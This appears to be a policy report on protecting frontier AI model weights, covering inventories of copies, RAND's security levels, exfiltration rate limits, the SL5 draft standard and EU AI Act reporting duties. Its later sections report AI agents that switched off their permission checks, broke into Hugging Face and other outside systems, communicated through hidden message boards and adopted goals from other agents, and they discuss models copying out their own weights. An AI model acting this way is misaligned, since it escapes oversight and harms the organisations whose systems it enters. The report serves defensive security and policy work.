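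Customers' versions of a model can multiply quickly. When a customer tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer. AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) explains that customers can share some types of model with other accounts and copy them to other regions. The developer might not hear about these copies, so the host would have to report them, at least for models above some level of capability.

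Copies in memory are too numerous to list. Suppose the invented developer always has 2,000 copies running on Host A, and each lasts eight hours before the host shuts it down and loads another. Host A then loads 6,000 copies a day, or about 540,000 in a 90-day quarter, and a list of the running copies would be completely out of date within eight hours. The table therefore gives the whole fleet one row, with a maximum number of copies. A fuller report would add who can start a copy and whether the host clears the memory afterwards.

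Open release makes most of the table pointless for the released file, because anyone may have a copy and no one can count the copies. The developer still has its title and its licence, but these may have little effect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for military purposes that the licence prohibited. A developer that has released only some versions has more to report, since it may be keeping a stronger model or one with fewer safeguards. The same paper suggests restricting downloads of some models to vetted researchers, or letting researchers work with a model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. A list of holders would still be meaningful under either arrangement.

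### The comparison with nuclear material

Governments already require inventories of another dangerous thing. Operators of nuclear plants keep accounts of their plutonium and enriched uranium, and inspectors check them with a simple sum:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90. If inspectors find 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. The difference could be due to measurement error, material stuck in the pipes, or theft, and the plant has to explain it.

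The same calculation would not detect a theft of weights, because stealing plutonium leaves a shortage but copying weights leaves the original in place. A developer that starts the quarter with seven copies, and makes and deletes none, will still count seven at the end if a thief has made an eighth. Counting the developer's copies also can't confirm that an evaluator has given up the model. An evaluator that deletes its copy at the end of a contract may have kept another, whereas a laboratory that ships its plutonium back no longer has it.

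The comparison fails for the purpose that matters most, but inventories of weights can still turn up authorised copies that everyone had forgotten, like the 40 checkpoints in the example, and a thief could steal those. They are also more exact in one respect, because a hash can confirm that a file is intact without measurement error. An inspector would learn more about theft, though, from records of who read or moved the weights than from a count of files.

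Someone would have to examine those records. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing government auditors inside AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor could compare the inventory with the access logs and ask why a research account with no current project had read a checkpoint.

Governments could also try to make weights more like nuclear material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that export controls work reasonably well for things that are material and traceable, but weights are neither. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few physical locations, perhaps the data centre where it was trained and a few others. The aim is to let one country monitor how another uses a model, which requires observing every running copy. Confining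 the weights would also shorten the inventory and leave fewer places to protect. This would work only if the weights stayed there, and the paper warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

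## Which security measures are expected, and how is their strength graded?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades security by the strongest attacker it should stop, because a defence that stops an amateur may barely slow down an intelligence agency. A government therefore couldn't tell how hard a model's weights would be to steal just from knowing where every copy is or having a list of security measures. The Financial Times used RAND's scale when it reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3.

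### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people according to its breakdown, or 31 according to its conclusion. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. The rest were government security officials, industry security experts and insider-threat specialists.

With help from experts, "Securing AI Model Weights" divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the largest state operations, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine groups. It included an attack if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system, or if several experts vouched for undisclosed cases. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely.

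Fifteen of the 38 attack methods are familiar forms of hacking, such as exploiting flaws in software, stealing passwords, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Another fifteen exploit access to buildings, suppliers or staff, and range from bribing an employee to a military takeover of the site. Three involve eavesdropping or reaching networks that have no connection to the internet. The remaining five, which include distillation, are specific to AI.

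The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was a technology company with ordinary security. RAND then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level at which attackers could realistically use the attack it prevents. Eight attacks, for example, were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so only companies worried about spies need to defend against them.

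The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about what the best-resourced states can do. Many national security experts said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list that relies largely on public cases probably understates the threat.

### The five levels

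| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | No number given | Can be one person |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | No number given | Qualified people on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | At least two dozen people, or 5% of the company's staff if that is more |
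| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | About 100 people or more |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | No new number |

Two layers are independent if each should hold even after an attacker has defeated the other. If an attacker has a 1 in 5 chance of breaking any given layer, the chance of breaking two independent layers is 1 in 25, the chance of breaking four is 1 in 625, and the chance of breaking all eight is about 1 in 390,000. This calculation doesn't apply if the layers aren't independent, for example because a single administrator controls several of them.

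The definitions are weaker than they look. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state hackers, but RAND says the top countries can mount more than 100 such operations a year. If a system stops 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. SL5 is defined even more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

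A reported grade can also be ambiguous. RAND defines each level by the attackers it would stop, then suggests measures that should achieve this. It warns that the measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that reports "SL3" might therefore mean that it has put all the suggested measures in place, or just that it believes it would stop a criminal syndicate. A useful security disclosure would specify which.

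A single grade for a whole company can be misleading too. Heavy spending on software security may not stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights, and a thief can take them from a poorly guarded backup however well the other copies are protected. The company's grade should be that of its worst-protected copy, which would probably be one of the 40 checkpoints in the invented inventory.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only about the details of SL3. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation with top priority. A company that claims SL4 or SL5 therefore needs to justify its claim much more fully than one that claims SL2.

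### What each kind of measure stops

The simplest protection is to keep the weights in fewer places. At SL2 they stay on servers and off laptops, and at SL3 the company keeps a small number of centrally managed copies that researchers can't add to. This deals with forgotten copies and makes the other measures cheaper, because every copy needs its own guards and monitoring.

RAND also suggests limiting how many people have access at SL3. Up to 20 people could copy the weights, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on them through an interface that restricts its output. Limiting access leaves fewer people for a thief to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Some of the experts insisted that the total had to fall to the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unjustified.

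Requiring approval from several people protects against a lone insider or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy of the weights. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect, so that a thief who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. These measures do little against colleagues who conspire or who approve requests without reading them.

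Most people who work with a model don't need the weights. A hardened interface lets them run the model or train it further without giving them a copy of the weights. Such an interface is hard to design, because even a function that returns a single weight can leak the model if someone can call it a trillion times. Many research tools, including popular ones for debugging and for studying how models work, need full access to the weights and so fall short of SL3.

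Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable to anyone without the key. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an attacker who controls the machine may be able to read them then. Confidential computing addresses this by running only approved code in an isolated area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI chips and did not protect them against physical attack.

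Part of that gap remains. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top level, notes that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs still do not cover physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for stronger hardware protection of weights in highly sensitive national security settings.

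Vetting and monitoring deal with people who have legitimate access. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 the company checks every employee's background and screens those who can reach the weights every six months. It also trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. This makes the training worthwhile, although colleagues apparently noticed nothing in the other 60%.

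Software can watch for signs that people miss, such as a sudden jump in outgoing traffic. RAND also suggests planting fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm when somebody opens them. Many experts thought these decoys were ineffective.

Supply-chain checks cover what the company buys and the outside providers it hires. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the company itself. No third-party service may access the weights, and any cloud copies should be kept on a network reserved for sensitive data, on machines that no other organisation shares. These requirements are hard to reconcile with selling a model through a service like Bedrock, where AWS holds the copy, unless AWS counts as part of the developer's own storage. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4.

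For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want companies to inspect critical hardware with X-rays and other methods. They also want every link between sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. They treat outside data as part of the supply chain, because someone could plant text in it that sabotages a model during training. They concede that current methods of detecting such text are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

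Guards and walls protect against intruders and planted devices. At SL3, at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints separate the machines from any public space. Guards sweep the premises for intruders, perhaps hourly, and for unauthorised devices, perhaps monthly. A device sweep might find something like the recorder behind the television at OpenAI, if it covered conference rooms as well as data centres.

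At SL5, guards are armed and nobody works alone. Thiergart and colleagues borrow from US rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, including a ban on phones, almost no windows, and shielding against spies who read the faint electrical signals equipment gives off. Shielded racks would weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

All of these measures can fail without anyone noticing, so companies pay outsiders to attack them. At SL2 an accredited firm does this before the company considers the system secure. SL3 calls for an elite team with a large budget, the system's code and an employee's login, so the team can also test what an insider could do. At SL4 the company places software inside the protected area, where the software keeps trying to get a copy of itself out.

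If one layer fails in such a test, RAND counts the whole system as having failed, even if the other layers would have stopped a real thief. This is strict but sensible, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a team that fails to get in may have missed one.

### How long does it take to copy 2 terabytes?

A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights even after other measures have failed and nobody has noticed. It works because the weights are enormous and a model's answers are small.

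The weights of the trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits a second it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, so a thief who starts on Friday evening finishes before the staff return on Monday.

RAND suggests far lower limits. At SL3, one option is to have researchers work with the weights through an interface that lets out no more than 1% of the weights' size each year. At SL4, hardware limits the combined output of all network connections to about 5% of the weights' size a year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network by any route, including disks and paper.

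| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 3 years 4 months | 10 months |
| 5% of the full file a year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1% of the full file a year | 100 years | 25 years |

Oddly, the SL5 limit is the loosest of RAND's three for a model of this size. It allows 50 gigabytes a month, which is 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the file. But SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the 5% limit would still apply to network connections, and the monthly allowance would mainly matter for what people physically carry out.

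The column for the compressed copy is the safer guide, because a thief doesn't need the weights at full precision. RAND advises companies to assume half a byte per parameter, and adds that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the compressed copy is 125 gigabytes, which a thief could steal in 15 months under the 5% limit. RAND therefore recommends setting limits as though the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. The 5% limit would then allow 10 gigabytes a year, and stealing the same 125 gigabytes would take more than 12 years.

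A limit this tight gives the defenders years to notice the theft, and the stolen model would be badly out of date by the time the thief had all of it. The limit does not prevent distillation or stop someone from carrying out a drive. Passwords, encryption keys and research ideas are small enough to get out under almost any limit. If much smaller models become dangerous, their weights will also be small enough to get out.

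The limit also restricts legitimate use. At about 2 kilobytes per answer, 100 gigabytes a year allows 50 million answers, or about 137,000 a day. A service with a million users who each ask one question a day would need about seven times that. The company could spread its customers over several sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but a thief who got into several sites could then take more in total.

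RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The first group seems to have the better argument for internal research, since researchers can do much of their analysis where the weights are kept and send out only the results. The calculation above supports the sceptics for a popular commercial product.

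### What has changed since 2024

The most detailed later work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. In the talk *Security*, its co-leader Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, including chip suppliers and data centre operators. By March 2026, when the draft standard came out, the technical group alone had 100. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the draft's acknowledgements for their contributions, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

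Thiergart and colleagues keep RAND's top class of attacker but turn its suggested measures into something closer to rules, written as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. An attacker in this class is an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, state infrastructure, and expertise years ahead of anything public.

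Thiergart and colleagues' biggest revision is to plan SL5 mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. RAND had assumed that developers would want to sell their models online, and thought this would require sealed devices for running them that nobody had yet built. In the revised plan, the SL5 network has no outside connections. Within it, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run.

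This largely avoids the problem of 137,000 answers a day, because the network serves no public customers. But if the company also sold the same model through an ordinary cloud service, a thief would target that copy instead. SL5 in this form makes sense for a model the company keeps to itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2 when it was internal.

The draft keeps RAND's idea of a hard limit on outgoing data but leaves the figure as an open question. It extends protection to research, software, and model inputs and outputs, and it covers sabotage as well as theft. So far, it includes only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, so a company could follow the whole draft and still be well short of SL5.

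Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. This matters to a government reading a company's report, because "certified to SL5 requirements" might mean only that the company had approved its own facilities.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the original method to the techniques and know-how that make models better. It lists 44 kinds of attack and sets out five parallel security levels. A thief with the right insights could train a rival model without stealing the weights, and some insights can be conveyed in a brief conversation, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect them. RAND considers insights harder to protect than weights, although it thinks most frontier developers might already be taking the measures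 at the lower levels.

### When the model is the insider

RAND defines its levels in terms of human attackers. Thiergart and colleagues add the possibility that an AI model might sabotage research or copy out its own weights, because it has developed the wrong goals or because someone has tampered with it. They treat this as an insider threat, which is a good comparison because a model that does research for the company has legitimate permission to write code and start computing jobs. The Anthropic agent that started other agents with their permission checks switched off had been given an ordinary task by an employee.

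Many of the defences against spies also work against a model. A physical limit on outgoing data applies whether a person or a model is sending it. If only signed code can run next to the weights, a model can't run its own unsigned code there. Thiergart and colleagues would confine the model's experiments to separate machines. The SL4 test in which software tries to get itself out closely resembles an escape attempt by a model.

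Vetting doesn't work on a model, because it has no references to interview and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. Requiring two people to approve code is also much less useful if both rely on the same model to check it. The draft doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, though its authors expect to add them.

### What stronger security costs

Stronger security slows research down. In a Weight Enclave, researchers could not write a few lines of code and run them immediately, because every program would first have to be tested and signed. Separate enclaves could exchange large amounts of data only on encrypted disks carried by hand. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They speculate about a method that would need only one exchange of disks a day.

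How much the security measures would disrupt work is disputed. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that seemed likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Limits on who can use the weights disrupt work less if the hardened interfaces are good, because researchers who lose direct access can still do most of their work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that closing the gaps will take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Staff costs are the easiest to estimate. If we guess that each member of a security team costs $500,000 a year, RAND's SL4 team of 100 would cost $50 million a year. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can afford that. Special hardware and rebuilt data centres would add to this, and could easily cost more than the team.

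Spending more money can't shorten the work much. A chip's security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts, so a company that wants them has to persuade the chipmaker years in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that securing supply chains and facilities would probably take years. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

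That could be too late for the main use the Task Force has in mind. Its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years away from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, the models that most need SL5 could exist before the buildings and chips meant to protect them.

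### Can a company reach SL5 alone?

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving all of it would probably require help from the national security community. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from a co-author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

The argument for government help is strongest for personnel security. Thiergart and colleagues propose that employees fill in a private version of the government's security clearance form, and that the company interview people who know those in the most sensitive jobs. But a company can't search classified files for signs that an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but doubt that it is strong enough. They also note that privacy laws in California and Illinois may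 restrict monitoring.

Ordinary companies also can't buy some equipment. Encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to its highest standard and a programme of trusted chip suppliers are available only to government and its contractors.

A company could still do much of SL5 by itself. The American rules for secure rooms are public, and anyone with enough money can follow them, hire guards and disconnect a network. RAND says it left out solutions that needed novel research, and that a company wouldn't need government accreditation. A strict limit on outgoing data also makes imperfect vetting less dangerous, because a spy on the staff would still have to get the weights out of the building.

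State help does not guarantee success either. RAND's examples of severe breaches include breaches of several US intelligence agencies, which had the clearances and equipment that companies lack. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign power, but a developer with reason to fear its own government would not become safer by accepting that government's help.

A company can't credibly claim to withstand a thousand-person operation if it has no good way to tell whether one of the 20 people who can copy its weights belongs to that operation. It needs the government's help with better background checks, warnings about particular threats, and permission to buy restricted equipment. Thiergart and colleagues suggest arranging this help through classified contracts, information-sharing agreements, or new legislation. To check the right people, the government would have to know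 who they are, so the company would have to hand over much of what a report on possession and access would contain.

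## What must developers tell European regulators?

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, already gives the biggest AI developers three separate duties: to protect their model weights, to tell regulators how they protect them, and to report breaches. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are about as capable as the most advanced ones and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American draft.

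*Article 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, requires providers, the companies that put models on the market, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

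Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can also demand the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge whether a company complies. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for their mistakes. Article 78 requires the authorities to keep trade secrets and similar information confidential, and *Article 55* applies this to what companies submit about their security.

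The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Above a turnover of €500 million, the 3% figure is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to inadequate security and to a false answer about it, if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that honestly reports weak security could therefore still be fined, whereas it would have fully complied with the American scheme.

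### Naming the attacker

The Act doesn't define "adequate". Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies can choose to sign. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, each signatory should set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop.

The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes the outsiders as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with good hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is roughly the attacker that RAND's SL3 should stop. State hackers are covered only as "other expected threat actors", so each company decides whether it expects them. The developer of one of the world's best models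 could hardly claim not to expect them, but the Code doesn't specify how strong a state operation the developer's defences should withstand.

The Code defines insider threats broadly, including senior managers, spies who have joined the staff, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy out their own weights. By contrast, Anthropic's risk report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its current protections should stop. If Anthropic's Security Goal leaves out the same people, the AI Office could reasonably ask which insiders the goal still covers.

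Appendix 4 of the Code lists protections and gives the purpose of each. A company may replace a measure with another that serves the same purpose, but it must justify the substitute to the AI Office. The list for weights starts with a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy. An alert should go off when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. The company should encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a dedicated chip. It should let only the staff who need to be there into its data centres, and inspect the sites for intruders and unauthorised devices.

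At least every six months, the company checks which people and programs can access the weights. It also checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights, and runs models in isolated environments so that they can't copy themselves out.

Much of this resembles RAND's suggestions for SL3, but without the numbers. The Code directs companies to limit how many people have direct access to the weights and mentions "output rate limiting" for interfaces, but sets no figure for either. It calls for outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, which the company itself would have to acknowledge. Two signatories could follow the Code and still have very different protections, so the AI Office can't learn much from a signature alone.

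A company needn't apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief has little reason to steal a closed model that is worse than a free one, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is worse at most things but better at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens.

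### What reaches the AI Office, and when

Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The first, the Framework, describes how the company manages serious risks in general, including the security it would add as its models become more dangerous. The company must give the office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published public-domain sample language for such a document. Anyone may copy it word for word, so a well-written Framework is weak evidence of good security.

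The second document, the Model Report, is more informative. It must state the Security Goal, describe all security measures in place, and explain how they meet the goal. The explanation covers how far the measures align with standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example of such guidance. The company also attaches any reports from outside security reviews that it can share without breaking confidentiality. It may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

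The Model Report describes protections but needn't contain the register of copies. The AI Office would learn that a developer keeps a register, but not that one row is marked "not known" for a cloud host. The Office could request the register under Article 91. The Code also doesn't require developers to report who could lawfully demand a copy of the weights, which they might have disclosed in answering the US order's question about "ownership".

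The company must normally send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version straight away and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version covers the reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks, but not the section on security measures. European customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office reads how the company protects its weights.

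For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. If a developer gave an unchanged model to three new cloud hosts, the six-month rule wouldn't require an update, although the weights would now be in three more companies' data centres. The developer would have to report the change only if it had reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer held. The American draft had a similar gap for copies given to contractors.

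The public sees less than regulators do, because signatories publish only summaries of both documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal commercially sensitive information. The published version of a Model Report includes a high-level description of the security measures, and the company decides how much detail to give.

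### Five days to report a theft

Unlike the American draft, the Code sets a deadline for reporting a theft of weights. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Taking weights counts as such a breach, whether a person or the model itself takes them. The definition also includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, so the company can't wait for proof that a copy was taken.

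Suppose a thief copies a signatory's weights on 2 June and the company notices on 20 June. Its first report is due by 25 June and must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 23 July. If the company resolves the incident on 1 September, the final report is due by 31 October and must include an analysis of the causes.

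The five-day deadline is short compared with the five weeks Fireworks took to say publicly that models were affected. But it starts only when the developer becomes aware of the breach, and a developer whose weights are in a cloud account it can't enter may depend on the host to tell it. Under the Code, signatories should tell other companies and users about direct channels for reporting incidents, but the Code can't make a host check for theft.

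### Who signed, and what the others must show

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission counts most of the relevant providers as signatories in its set of answers on enforcement, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

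A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act. *Article 55* requires it to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. It could use different security measures and a different form of report, but would have to defend them without relying on the Code's list. The five-day deadline would not bind it, because the Act only says "without undue delay". The Commission could still use five days as a benchmark.

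The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But if the Commission fines a company that has signed the Code, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

### The first requests for information

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's Muse Spark also reached outside systems during evaluations, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying.

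According to Zhang, OpenAI's own report on the attack found that the models had been running with reduced safeguards. Some pursued their task too persistently, communicated without permission, or adopted goals that other agents passed to them. Zhang adds that, according to outside investigators, OpenAI staff had already noticed in May and June that agents were communicating through hidden message boards, but let the training continue.

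The incidents matter for weight security because an agent that can escape a test environment and get into another company's servers may also be able to copy out its own weights. Nobody has reported that the agents took their developers' weights. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

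The Commission then used its new power to demand information for the first time. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August. A law firm's account on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had already discussed the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August. The later date probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29–30 August.

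The Commission sent out two sets of questions, one of them to developers of advanced models about security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models and physical infrastructure, and above all how they stopped humans or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. According to Mondaq, the security questions covered physical, human and AI-related risks.

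The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same figure for all the requests combined and places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The number of companies that received the security questions is not public, so we can't conclude that 30 developers had to explain how they guard their weights.

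The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Zhang lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but the three companies didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, and that others had not because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. A company that received no request might therefore have told the AI Office more about its security than a company that received one.

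It is also unclear whether companies could safely ignore the letters, which Mätzler reports were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the Act lets companies decline a simple request about some AI systems but requires them to answer a formal decision. For general-purpose models, Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the provider to answer. Euractiv reports that the Commission sends a second request before fining a company for not answering. The Act seems to allow a fine after the first request, though the Commission may prefer to send a second.

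### Can the Commission check the answers?

A false answer carries a large fine, but only if the European Commission discovers that it is false. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out how the Commission can examine a model. The Commission may demand access to the weights and to the machines that run them, including every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the examination, and they must have proper security and keep what they learn confidential.

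The Commission may require a company to switch off logs of what evaluators do, to the extent necessary to keep an evaluation confidential. This is sensible because a company that could watch the tests might tune its model to pass them. But it could also weaken the protection of the weights, because the same logs help the company notice a thief, including one using an evaluator's stolen login. A company could reduce the risk by giving evaluators a separate machine without logs and still monitoring every connection out of it, if the Commission agreed that this kept the tests confidential.

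Access to a model doesn't let anyone check the guards at a data centre. Mondaq's account mentions powers to inspect premises and interview people in connection with certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. An inspection of a chatbot's operations might show something about the weights behind it. It is less clear that the Commission could enter a building solely to see how a company protects its model.

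The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, and weight security is only part of their work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people can read every Model Report but would struggle to test many of the claims.

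### Models that nobody can buy

A developer's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released, such as Anthropic's Model 2 in August 2026. But the EU AI Act mostly regulates models that companies place on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

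According to Zhang, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was for internal research and never meant for release, so it is uncertain whether the duties on security and incident reporting applied to it. Zhang considers this a structural flaw and argues that the drafters imagined a finished product, while developers keep retraining existing models that can do damage before anyone sells them. OpenAI's notice to the EU doesn't settle whether the duties applied, because a company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

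The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its *General FAQ* says that placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. But this applies to a model that the company has built into its own system and either sold or put into service. The Act counts a company's own use as putting into service only if it happens in the EU, so an American company that kept a model in an American laboratory might still fall outside the rules.

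Some duties begin before a model is sold. Companies have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for testing before a model first goes on the market. Signatories of the Code promise to secure a model throughout its life, including during development. The Code counts different versions of a model together, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards, so they can't leave an unrestricted test version unguarded just because customers use a safer one.

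Put together, these rules seem to cover more than critics suggest, though not everything:

| Situation | Do the security duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Model on sale in the EU | Yes |
| Unreleased version of a model on sale | Yes, for signatories of the Code |
| Model in training that the company plans to sell in the EU | For signatories yes, but the AI Office may not see a Model Report until launch |
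| Internal model that is essential to a service sold in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Research model that stays outside the EU and supports no product there | Probably not |

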